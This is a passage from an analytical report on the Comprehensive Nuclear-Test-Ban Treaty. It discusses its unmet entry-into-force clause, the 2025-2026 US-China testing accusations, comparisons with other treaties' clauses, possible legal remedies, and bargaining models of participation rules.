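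North Korea soon came under a stricter ban than the treaty's signatories. On 14 October 2006 the UN Security Council adopted a binding resolution demanding that North Korea carry out no further tests. It carried out five more, the last in 2017, and the network detected all of them. In 2018 it promised to suspend testing. By June 2022 there were reports that it might start again, and Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, asked it to renew the promise, according to CTBTO (2022). The binding resolution did not stop a government determined to test, which is a reason not to expect too much from the treaty's entry into force.

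Nobody has carried out a real inspection in the treaty's thirty years, but the Commission keeps its inspectors in practice with exercises. It held large ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and planned a third in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to CTBTO (2025). Floyd told Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were taking part. Organisers had planted evidence of an imaginary test. One team played the inspectors, another played the country under inspection, and others played the governments that had asked for the search.

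### The duty that comes with a signature

The treaty's own ban does not yet bind anyone, so the legal restraint on its signatories comes largely from their duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat its object and purpose. For a state that has ratified, this duty can end if the treaty's entry into force is unduly delayed, but Article 18 sets no such limit for a state that has only signed. After thirty years, Britain and France, which have ratified, could therefore make a better legal case for testing than the United States or China, which have only signed, though neither Britain nor France has tried to do so. Russia returned to the rule for signatories when it withdrew its ratification in 2023.

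Article 18 matters mainly for the five nuclear-weapon states and Israel, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already bars the test ban's other signatories from testing. Article 18 does not cover India or Pakistan, which never signed the test ban.

Governments could argue about which acts would defeat the treaty's purpose, but on 15 September 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear test explosion would. The Security Council took note of their declaration that month in resolution 2310, its first devoted to the treaty. The resolution called on the remaining Annex 2 states to ratify and urged all governments to support the CTBTO, but it did not impose a new ban. Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental groups, notes that Israel was among the resolution's 42 co-sponsors.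 The resolution's main legal value is as evidence that the five accept a duty not to test, which makes it awkward for any of them to deny that duty later.

A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join, and a letter to the UN Secretary-General would be enough. The United States did this in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, in a note of a few sentences. Article 18 does not require a notice period or reasons, unlike the test ban's own withdrawal clause.

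It is less clear whether a government can end the duty by accident. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not ask the Senate to approve the test ban but would keep supporting the Commission. A lawyer could argue that this made clear that the United States did not intend to join. But the United States has never sent a letter to that effect, and the joint statement of 2026 counts every signatory as legally bound.

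### Tests before and after 1996

The usual tally counts devices exploded together as one test, so the five devices India said it exploded in May 1998 count as two tests.

| State | First test | Last acknowledged test | Total | After the treaty opened for signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1992 | 1,030 | 0 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 1949 | 1990 | 715 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1991 | 45 | 0 |
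| France | 1960 | January 1996 | 210 | 0 |
| China | 1964 | July 1996 | 45 | 0 |
| India | 1974 | 1998 | 3 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 1998 | 2 | 2 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2017 | 6 | 6 |

Governments carried out about 40 nuclear tests a year on average before the treaty opened for signature, and have carried out ten in total in the thirty years since. Supporters often credit the treaty with this change, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September 2026 that it "brought an end to a dangerous, deadly era".

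The timing does not fit that claim very well. The number of tests fell from 18 in 1990 to one in 1993, before the Geneva talks began. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium and lost its main test site when Kazakhstan closed it in 1991. The American moratorium followed in 1992 and stopped British testing too. These three states accounted for almost nine-tenths of all tests before 1996, and they stopped without a treaty.

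The talks did influence France and China. Both were still testing in 1995, and both ended their programmes while negotiators were finishing the text. Without a treaty to join, they probably would have stopped later or not at all. The prospect of a ban had this effect before any state could ratify the treaty.

States that had not signed carried out all ten later tests. Much of this difference between signatories and other states may reflect selection rather than restraint from signing, because a government that expects to test has good reason not to sign. India, for one, refused to sign partly because it wanted to remain free to test. Some difference would therefore appear even if signing had no effect.

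Lack of need explains some of the restraint since 1996, especially by the United States, which can maintain its warheads without testing. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported a consensus among specialists that new American tests would lead other states to test too and let them catch up. If so, those states have something to learn from testing, and lack of need poorly explains their restraint. China has carried out 45 tests and is expanding its arsenal, yet it has not openly tested for thirty years.

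China's restraint is the best evidence that the treaty matters, but a simple bargain could also explain it, since China may lose more from renewed American testing than it would gain from its own. The treaty helps to sustain such a bargain because it sets the limit at zero and its monitoring network would expose any sizeable test. India and Pakistan have kept their moratoriums since 1998 without signing, so a state can refrain from testing without signing the treaty. On this evidence, the treaty deserves little credit for the fall in testing before 1994, a good deal for how quickly France and China stopped, and probably some for how little testing there has been since.

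### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

At the end of October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some listeners feared a return to explosive testing, while others thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, carries out tests on nuclear weapons, and regularly does so without nuclear explosions. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said on 2 November that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

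Three days later, President Putin responded that Russia would keep its obligations under the test ban but would answer in kind if the United States or another signatory tested. He told officials to draw up proposals on whether to begin preparing for tests.

Floyd said on 30 October that the monitoring system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2025). The next dispute showed that this claim was too strong.

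On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secret nuclear testing in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament. He said one nuclear explosion took place on 22 June 2020 (The News, 2026). He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and had hidden its activities by "decoupling", according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026). Decoupling means exploding a device inside a large underground cavity, so that less of the energy reaches the rock as a seismic wave.

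Floyd replied the same day, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), that the system had detected no event at that time "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". He added that it could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited the finding on 11 February to refute the American charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

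The finding did not rule out a Chinese test. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) said the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, on the date in question. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and their cause could not be established "with this data alone". Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that the station that detected them was in Kazakhstan.

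A rough calculation shows why the signal fits both governments' accounts. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put its magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Seismologists often estimate the yield of a test in hard rock with the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes).

For a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm is −2.27 and the yield is about 5.4 tonnes. A mining blast could easily be that large, and a small earthquake could have the same magnitude. But a well-made cavity can make an explosion look up to about 70 times smaller, which would allow a real yield of up to about 380 tonnes, within the range DiNanno mentioned. The formula comes from much larger tests and few cavities would work so well, so the calculation shows only that the accusation is physically possible.

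The American case therefore depends on intelligence that Washington has not published. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, thinks US officials had high confidence in it because members of Congress with access to Biden-era assessments have not disputed them, though that is indirect evidence at best. PISM also says the passage of time and the lack of on-site inspections make the dispute hard to resolve objectively. Newsday reported that China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament called the charge "merely a pretext for resuming its own nuclear testing".

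Neither side has gone further. Kimball said in September 2026 that the United States had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring it. On 30 September the US agency responsible for warheads set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, and that the Trump administration was pressing for them. An agreement on visits would give the two governments some of what the treaty's inspections were meant to provide.

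### The price of the delay

The delay has done little harm to the detection of large explosions, because the monitoring network's instruments would be no more sensitive if the treaty were in force. The network has detected every declared test this century and has kept running through disputes among its most powerful members. In 2025 the Commission certified a new station in China and trained station operators in Russia, two years after Russia withdrew its ratification.

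The treaty's missing powers matter for small explosions, because seismic stations cannot settle an argument over an event of a few tonnes and inspectors might. Inspectors would have had to arrive quickly to use xenon-133 as evidence, since less than one part in 2,000 remains sixty days after a test. The United States made its accusation public more than five years after the event, so an inspection in 2026 would have had to rely on longer-lasting evidence, such as a cavity or a shaft, if the inspectors could find the right place.

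Floyd is right that these powers "can only be used once" the treaty enters into force. But only parties can request inspections or be required to admit them to their territory, and the United States and China have declined to ratify. Under the clauses that negotiators rejected in 1996, which required only a set number of ratifications, the treaty would have been in force for about 25 years and inspectors would be ready to travel, but the United States still could not have sent them to China's test site at Lop Nur.

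## Writing a way out: other treaties' clauses and the remedies left for this one

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also had a named-state clause, and entered into force 66 days after signing. The clause named only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, which had written the treaty and wanted it. In *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* (2017), David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, writes that the negotiators chose not to wait for France and China, which were unlikely to join soon. He points out that if the 1963 treaty had used the 1996 treaty's list, it still would not be in force, because China, France, North Korea, Vietnam and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have never joined it.

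The table sets the test ban beside seven other treaties. Times run from the day each treaty opened for signature.

| Treaty | Rule | Time to entry into force | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Three named states | 2 months | France, China |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | Every state in Latin America, plus outside powers, unless a state waives this for itself | 14 months for the first states, 35 years for the whole region | Argentina, Brazil and Chile until 1994, Cuba until 2002 |
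| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The same three named states and any 40 others | 20 months | India, Israel, Pakistan; France and China until 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | 4 years 3 months | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Nine of the 44 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 6 years 11 months | United States |
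| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 states with 55 percent of world greenhouse gas emissions | 6 months | Iran, among others; the United States joined but has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 states | 3 years 4 months | Every nuclear-armed state |

The speed at which these treaties entered into force is a poor basis for ranking their clauses, because their obligations also affected how long they took. The two climate agreements use almost the same formula, yet Kyoto took about thirteen times as long as Paris to enter into force. Kyoto set binding limits on industrial countries' emissions, while Paris lets each government choose its own target and does not legally require it to meet that target. The 1963 treaty was quick partly because its three named states could go on testing underground. The 2017 treaty requires its members to give up nuclear weapons,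 but nearly all of them had already renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Drafters also choose strict clauses when they expect trouble, so a treaty with a strict clause may be slow to take effect because of the disagreement that led to the clause. A fairly long list of required states can work if every state on it wants the treaty. The 1990 treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe required ratification by all 22 of its original signatories and was fully in force within two years.

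The histories of these treaties are more useful than their dates because they show how a clause changes what governments do while deciding whether to ratify.

### The chemical convention and the US Senate

In September 1996 the Clinton administration withdrew the Chemical Weapons Convention from a planned Senate vote because it expected to lose. On 31 October Hungary became the 65th state to ratify. Under the convention's number clause, the treaty would then enter into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, whatever the Senate did.

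Senators could no longer stop the convention from taking effect, only keep the United States out of it. If it stayed out, the country could not sit on the 41-state executive council that members would soon elect, and its citizens could not work as inspectors. Members also had to stop trading certain chemicals with outsiders, some immediately and others after three years, and the American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, and the United States ratified it the next day, as did China.

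The deadline was only one reason the United States ratified the convention. A 1985 law already required the US army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so the country gave up little of military value by ratifying. The industry that the convention would regulate also supported it. Opponents used the deadline to bargain. The Senate attached 28 conditions, and Clinton agreed to reorganise the foreign affairs agencies, which Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had long demanded.

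Still, the states that mattered joined the convention after it had started without them. Russia, which had the world's largest declared stockpile, ratified in November 1997, six months after it took effect. Iran and Pakistan joined at about the same time.

A test ban with a number clause could have set a similar deadline, but states would have had less reason to meet it. A state outside the test ban would lose a council seat and the right to request inspections, but no trade, because the treaty does not restrict commerce with outsiders. So no American industry would have told senators in 1999 that it would lose sales if the United States stayed out.

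### Kyoto and the price of Russia's ratification

The Kyoto Protocol did not name any state whose ratification it needed, but Russia still gained a veto over its entry into force because the arithmetic changed after the negotiations ended.

The United States accounted for 36.1 percent of the relevant emissions and Russia for 17.4 percent. At first neither could block the protocol alone, because even without the United States the other industrial countries had 63.9 percent, above the required 55. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, the remaining countries could lose only 8.9 percentage points and still reach 55. Russia's share was nearly twice that, which gave it a veto. Japan's 8.5 percent was slightly too small for a veto until Australia, with 2.1 percent, also refused to ratify in 2002. The protocol then could not enter into force without both Russia and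 Japan.

Russia had already begun to use its position. In November 2001 the other governments raised the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said the EU had met Russia halfway and that this was bound to help on Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it entered into force in February 2005.

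The trade agreement's importance is uncertain, because Russia stood to gain from the protocol anyway. Its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 with the collapse of Soviet industry, so it could meet its target without effort and sell its unused allowances. The delay therefore looks more like bargaining than opposition. Other governments could satisfy Russia on acceptable terms, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states would not accept India's 1996 demand for a timetable for nuclear disarmament.

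A percentage rule is therefore safest when the threshold can be met without the largest participants. The industrial countries other than the United States, Russia and Australia had about 44 percent of the group's emissions, so a threshold of 40 percent would have given Russia no veto. The Paris Agreement kept the 55 percent figure but applied it to the whole world's emissions. China had about 20 percent and the United States 18, so even together they could not have blocked the agreement.

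### The Tlatelolco waiver

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, has a stricter condition for entry into force than the test ban's, but an easy way around it. Under Article 28, the treaty enters into force when every state in the region has ratified it and outside powers have ratified two protocols. One protocol covers outside powers' territories in the region. The other commits nuclear-armed states to respect the zone and not to threaten its members with nuclear weapons. But each state that ratifies the treaty has an "imprescriptible right to waive" these requirements, wholly or in part, by a declaration made when it ratifies or at any time afterwards.

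A state therefore decides separately whether to ratify and whether to waive the condition. If it does both, the treaty binds it immediately, alongside the other states that have waived. A state that ratifies without waiving has accepted the treaty but is not bound by it until the whole condition is met. Each state makes this choice for itself, without a conference. Koplow cites an account that the provision was a compromise between Mexico and Brazil, which disagreed about how strict the condition should be.

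The treaty took effect for its first members in April 1968. Its supporters urged every new member to waive the conditions for entry into force, and within eight years it was in force for about three-quarters of the eligible states. Brazil and Chile ratified without waiving the conditions, and Argentina signed but did not ratify. The treaty took effect for all three in 1994, and Cuba's ratification in 2002 completed the membership of 33.

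For most of that time, the treaty did not bind Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes. Both became bound by it after their civilian governments had wound down the two countries' nuclear rivalry, and it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to that. The waiver kept a working treaty available for 26 years, so nobody had to negotiate or revive one when the two governments changed their minds.

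A waiver like Tlatelolco's would have let Egypt ratify and then wait for Israel, whereas the waivers proposed for the test ban in Geneva relied on a collective decision. It would also have protected Russia from being bound before the United States. But it would not have satisfied Britain, which wanted the entry-into-force clause to put pressure on India. With such a waiver, the ban could have taken effect among willing states in the late 1990s, although France and the United Kingdom might have been the only nuclear-weapon states among them.

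### Why nobody can amend the list

The most direct remedy for the test ban would be to shorten Annex 2, but Article VII rules out amendments before the treaty enters into force. Even after that, according to the Centre for International Law's text, an amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties and fails if any party votes against it.

Koplow explains why treaty law offers so little help. Negotiators can rewrite anything before signature, and a treaty's own amendment rules apply once it enters into force. The test ban is between these stages. A new negotiation might lose its 179 ratifications, and because it is not in force, it has no parties to use the amendment article. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention already gives legal effect to the condition in Article XIV, but not to the amendment rules.

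In a paper that Japan funded, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2019), John Carlson suggests that the ratifying states could stop insisting on the missing ratifications. Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, says they could adopt a protocol or resolution declaring the treaty in force among themselves, set up its council and behave in every respect as members. He argues that "the law will follow the facts" if they all do so.

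Carlson requires consensus among all the states that have ratified, including any that miss the meeting. This is because each agreed to be bound on the condition that the 44 joined, and the others cannot remove that condition for a state that still wants it. Russia, a likely objector, is no longer among the ratifying states because it withdrew its ratification in 2023. But Arab governments that have ratified might still object to starting without Israel, and US allies might object to starting without the United States.

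Carlson finds it "highly unlikely" that the ratifying states would go ahead without the United States, which pays for much of the monitoring network. He concludes that all the ways of bringing the whole treaty into force early are unrealistic for now.

### Provisional application

Austria had proposed provisional application during the talks. This is one of two mechanisms in treaty law for covering the period between a treaty's conclusion and its entry into force, according to *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024). The other is the signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Provisional application goes much further because it makes the chosen provisions legally binding on the states that accept it.

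Governments have applied important treaties provisionally. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which set the rules for most world trade, operated that way for 47 years. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe began provisionally in July 1992, after the break-up of the Soviet bloc complicated ratification, and entered fully into force that November.

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows provisional application if the treaty provides for it, which the test ban does not, or if "the negotiating States" have agreed to it in some other way. India was a negotiating state, so if every such state has to agree, India can block this route as well.

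Carlson thinks another General Assembly resolution, adopted as the treaty itself was, would be enough to apply the treaty provisionally. He does not think a conference held under Article XIV could decide this, because its participants are not the same group as the negotiating states. Johnson (2003), in *Beyond Article XIV*, argued that the negotiating states had in effect already agreed to substantial provisional application when they set up the Preparatory Commission, and that any group of ratifying states could call a conference to extend it. Carlson's reading is closer to the wording of Article 25. But the dispute may matter little in practice, since states that want to bind themselves to one another can do so by a separate agreement.

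Johnson included a draft in her 2009 history. Her text would apply the whole treaty except Article XIV, on these terms:

- The agreement would cover every state that had ratified, unless it notified the UN Secretary-General that it did not consent.
- A state that had only signed could opt in by a similar notice.
- A state could withdraw only by citing extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests, as under the treaty itself.
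- Provisional application would end when the treaty entered into force.

The opt-out is meant to spare ratifying governments another round of approval at home. The opt-in is more ambitious, because Johnson intended it for governments whose legislatures were holding up ratification. An American president could in principle use it without the Senate, but that would cause a fight in Washington, where critics accused President Obama of bypassing the Senate in 2016 merely for seeking a Security Council resolution on testing. The withdrawal rule also matters, because Article 25 normally lets a state end provisional application just by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty.

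### Johnson's last resort

Johnson's view of when to apply the treaty provisionally changed with American politics. When some states raised the idea in 1999 and 2001, she thought it premature. By 2003 she considered it urgent, because she feared that the Bush administration would resume testing and destroy the treaty. In 2009, with Obama in office, she called it a last resort. She argued that governments should first try to persuade all nine missing states, and turn to provisional application if most of them had ratified and one or two still refused. She suggested that governments stop waiting in 2012.

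Her main reason was that no single government should be able to stop nearly everyone else from carrying out an agreed security measure. She also argued that a provisionally applied ban would make testing more politically damaging, give the United Nations firmer legal grounds to act against a violator, and give other states a stronger reason not to follow if one did test.

The remedy she set out in 2009 was meant for a treaty that only one or two states were still holding up after a deadline. That deadline passed fourteen years ago, but nine required ratifications are still missing. Using the remedy now would bind only France and the United Kingdom among the eight states that mattered most, unless some of the signatories opted in.

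Koplow reports that some experts fear outsiders could use provisional application as cover to delay full entry into force indefinitely. In her 2013 paper *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force*, Johnson answered that it would increase the incentives to bring holdouts in, because it would set Article XIV aside only until the condition was met. That explains why full entry into force would remain the legal goal, but it does not show that anyone would work harder to reach it. The trade agreement was applied provisionally for 47 years, which suggests that governments can get used to a temporary arrangement.

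Carlson's objections are more practical. Inspections need a council that can order them, so applying the whole treaty would mean setting up its institutions and deciding who pays. States that preferred the existing arrangement would stay in the Preparatory Commission, and the dispute could split its members. Some governments might need new approval at home because they had ratified on different terms. A campaign that attracted few states would make support for the ban look weaker than it is.

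For these reasons Carlson prefers a smaller step, provisional application of Article I alone. This would bind willing states not to test or help others to test, without new institutions or costs. It would have some value even for France and the United Kingdom, because it would replace their uncertain interim duty with a plain obligation. In March 2019 Carlson thought governments could launch the idea within three to six months, but they have not done so.

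### A supplementary agreement, as for the law of the sea

Koplow's preferred remedy is modeled on a 1994 agreement about the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The 1982 convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States and other industrial countries objected to Part XI, its rules for mining the deep seabed. By the early 1990s the convention was close to taking effect without most of them, and nobody could use its amendment procedures yet. Negotiators therefore wrote a second treaty, called an implementing agreement, that changed the mining rules without formally amending them.

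On 28 July 1994, less than four months before the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea entered into force, states finished an agreement changing its rules on seabed mining. States that had already ratified the convention could accept the changes by a simplified procedure, without a second ratification. To enter into force, the agreement needed 40 states, including at least seven from a group that had invested early in seabed mining, and at least five of those seven had to be developed countries. It applied provisionally from November 1994 and entered into force in July 1996. The United States took part provisionally for four years, but the Senate did not approve it, and the country has still not joined.

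Johnson's 2003 article cites the same episode as a success for provisional application. The article says that the convention had not reached 60 ratifications after ten years, and that the missing ones followed once the new agreement was in place. The dates support Koplow's account instead. The sixtieth ratification came in November 1993, before the agreement existed, and set the convention to take effect a year later. Governments therefore repaired the law of the sea convention under a deadline created by its 60-ratification clause, whereas the test ban has no such deadline.

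Koplow's draft for the test ban would incorporate the treaty by reference, replace the condition in Article XIV and add a waiver modelled on Tlatelolco. The agreement would take effect one year after twenty states had accepted it, and each of them would also have to ratify the original treaty. Each state could choose to be bound immediately, after a year, or only when all 44 had ratified, and could change that choice later. The year's delay would let a government see who else was joining. The United States, for example, might wait for Russia and China but not for North Korea.

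Legally, this would bring into force a copy of the test ban while the original kept waiting for the 44. Koplow admits that the result would be untidy, because some states would belong to a full organisation and others to a preparatory one, with the same staff but different dues. A state that preferred the original terms would also lose its power to hold up everyone else. He does not think this power deserves protection, since the new agreement would bind only those who accepted it.

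He also cites the legal scholar Gabriella Venturini, who considered the same model and thought it "highly unlikely" that governments would attempt anything so complex. The earlier cases give her some support. A 1973 convention on pollution from ships needed 15 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage to enter into force. Three years later, only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had joined, with less than 1 percent between them. After a series of tanker accidents, governments absorbed the convention into a 1978 protocol that let states postpone some of the rules, and the combined treaty entered into force in 1983. As with the law of the sea, governments brought the treaty into force by changing obligations that had kept important states away. Koplow's agreement would leave the test ban's obligations as they are and go ahead without the holdouts. That makes it easier to draft but gives the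 United States, China and India no new reason to join.

### A new treaty among willing states

Willing governments could also write a separate treaty that repeated the test ban with a looser entry-into-force clause. This would avoid the argument over what ratifying states may do to Article XIV. But it would give governments a chance to reopen terms they disliked in 1996, and each member would need to ratify again. Carlson mentions a shorter version in which the parties would declare that the existing treaty had entered into force for them, but it might still need new approval in many legislatures.

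The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, is already such a treaty in one respect, because it forbids its members to test nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the treaty has no network for detecting explosions. A new test ban could add inspections, but it would probably begin with a similar membership.

The remaining legal option is open to a single government, which can bind itself by a public declaration if it clearly intends to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done this when its leaders announced an end to nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Carlson suggests that states could coordinate declarations renouncing all nuclear explosions, and notes that a government cannot freely revoke one. India could make this commitment without signing the treaty or accepting Article XIV. So far it has treated its moratorium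 as a policy, which leaves it free to test again.

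## Working out whether naming a state helps: bargaining models and experiments

Weston, the British ambassador, expected that a clause naming India would make staying outside the treaty intolerable. Perkovich, the American specialist on South Asia, expected it to make joining politically harder. Both were predicting how a government behaves when a treaty cannot take effect without it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly for environmental treaties, and their models show what would have to be true for Weston to be right.

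### A treaty among three states

Suppose that states A, B and C are considering a treaty. Each state that joins gives up 3 units of benefit and provides 2 units to every state, including itself and any state outside the treaty. If only one state joins, it gives up 3 and receives 2, for a net loss of 1. If A and B join, each gives up 3 and receives 4, for a net gain of 1, while C receives 4 and gives up nothing. If all three join, each gives up 3 and receives 6, for a net gain of 3.

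If the treaty starts with any two ratifications, C does best by letting A and B go ahead without it, because it then gets 4 instead of 3. A clause that names all three states takes this option away. C must now choose between 3 and nothing, so it joins. A and B face the same choice and join too.

Now suppose that C's cost is 7, perhaps because it would have to give up a weapon it is still developing. The table shows what each state ends up with.

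| Outcome | A and B, each | C, if its cost is 3 | C, if its cost is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B join | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All three join | 3 | 3 | −1 |

If C's cost is 7, C refuses to join under any clause. Everyone then gets nothing if the clause names C, but A and B still get 1 each if it names only them.

So naming a state works against free riding, which means enjoying a treaty's benefits while others bear the costs, but it does not work on a state that would rather have no treaty than be in one. India in 1996 looks much more like the C whose cost is 7. The example also helps explain why India fought to get off the list, since that C gets 4 if it stays outside a working treaty and nothing if it prevents one.

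### Adding payments

Payments can change this result. If the clause names C and C's cost is 7, C needs a payment of 1 to be as well off as it would be without a treaty. A and B would each gain 3 from the full treaty, so together they would pay up to 6. A payment between 1 and 6 can therefore leave all three better off than having no treaty.

If the clause does not name C, C already gets 4 from the treaty between A and B. C would need a payment of 5 to join, because joining would replace that gain with a loss of 1. But C's joining would raise A's and B's gains only from 1 to 3 each, so together they would pay at most 4, and there is no deal. Naming C therefore makes a deal possible if the states can pay one another, but leaves all three with nothing if they cannot.

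The deal reduces the three states' combined payoff, though. They get 6 in total when only A and B join, but 5 when C also joins at a cost of 7, because C's membership provides only 6 in benefits. Payments only redistribute this total. A and B gain from naming C if they pay it less than 4, but C then gets less than 3, instead of the 4 it would have had outside. This gives India's complaint about coercion some economic basis. Article XIV imposed no duty on India, but a clause of this kind can still make refusal less attractive by taking away the benefits of other states' cooperation.

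Payments also reward bluffing. A and B may not know C's cost, so if it is 3, C can claim that it is 7 and hold out for money. Russia's delay over the Kyoto Protocol, whose target it could meet without effort, looks somewhat like this.

A and B must also agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the other did. *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang, 2024) addresses this by applying the minimum participation rule to the states that commit to pay instead of to the treaty's members.

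India demanded a disarmament timetable, which the five nuclear-weapon states refused to accept. Although the test-ban treaty had a clause suited to bargaining, there was therefore no deal that both sides would accept.

### Uncertainty and the value of a delayed waiver

Drafters rarely know whether a state's cost is closer to 3 or to 7. Let *q* be the probability that C's cost is 3, and suppose that payments are impossible. If the treaty doesn't name C, A and B get 1 each whatever C's cost. If it does, they get 3 each with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, so naming C is better for them if *q* is above one third. For the three states together, naming C yields a total of 9 with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, compared with a certain 6 without naming it, so naming C is better for the group only if *q* is above two thirds.

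This calculation assumes that A and B would give up their own treaty if C refused. But once C has refused, they would do better to drop the condition and take 1 each. If C expects this, it will refuse even when its cost is 3, and wait for its 4. The clause puts pressure on C only if A and B cannot easily change it later. Article XIV almost fully meets this requirement, because nobody can amend it before entry into force, but the same rigidity means that India's refusal keeps the treaty from taking effect for everyone else.

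A waiver available only after a delay is a compromise between these two problems. Suppose A and B may start without C after some years, and let *d* be the share of the treaty's value that remains if it starts late. If C's cost is 3, it gets 3 by joining now and 4*d* by waiting, so it joins now if *d* is below 0.75. If its cost is 7, A and B eventually get *d* each instead of nothing. With *d* at 0.7, naming C is worthwhile for A and B if *q* is above about 13 percent, compared with 33 percent without a waiver.

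The more impatient C is, the shorter the delay needs to be. If C values each year's benefits 5 percent less than the previous year's, *d* falls below 0.75 after about six years. At 10 percent, three years are enough. With these invented numbers, the two-year wait in the American and Australian proposals would have been too short to move C at either rate. Ramaker's five-year wait would have been long enough at 10 percent and slightly too short at 5 percent.

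### Why long lists fail

If each of 44 states has a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. For an even chance that all 44 ratify, each state would need to be about 98.4 percent likely to do so.

A rule requiring any 42 of the 44 states to ratify would succeed about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for a rule requiring all 44. The chances of exactly 44, 43 and 42 ratifications are about 10, 24 and 27 percent. However, drafters could not choose which two states stay out.

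These figures assume that states decide independently, but Pakistan is waiting for India, and large powers influence smaller ones. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* argues that when powerful states disagree about a treaty, those that prefer the status quo should discourage third parties from ratifying. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, nine or more would be missing only about three times in 10,000. Nine are missing today, so either some states must have been much less likely to ratify or the refusals are connected, and probably both are true.

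A treaty can be more likely to start when some of the states it requires decide together. Suppose each of the 44 states has a 95 percent chance of ratifying. If they all decide independently, the chance of getting all 44 is 10 percent, and the chance of getting at least 42 is 62 percent. If nine of them always decide as a group, those chances rise to 16 and 71 percent, because there are fewer separate decisions that could go wrong. But if the group refuses, a rule allowing two absences does not help, because nine states are missing.

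*Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty*, a 2013 draft by Köke and Lange, models negotiators who agree on a text without knowing what voters at home will want when the time comes to ratify. Some shocks move opinion everywhere, as a nuclear accident might, while others, such as an election, affect a single country. A higher ratification threshold makes each ratification more valuable, because it secures action by more countries, but it also requires more countries to ratify. Requiring every country to ratify is best if all the uncertainty comes from shared shocks, but a lower threshold can be better if it comes mainly from country-specific ones.

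Most of the test ban's known setbacks, such as India's election in 1996 and the quarrel between Clinton and the Senate in 1999, arose within individual countries rather than from a worldwide turn against the treaty. That counts in favour of a lower threshold, although the countries in the model are identical when they negotiate, whereas the 44 states were not.

### What the theory of participation rules recommends

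Early models of environmental treaties, including one that the economist Scott Barrett published in 1994, allowed groups of any size to form and usually predicted that only a few countries would cooperate (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012, *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*). Economists then asked whether requiring a minimum number of members would help.

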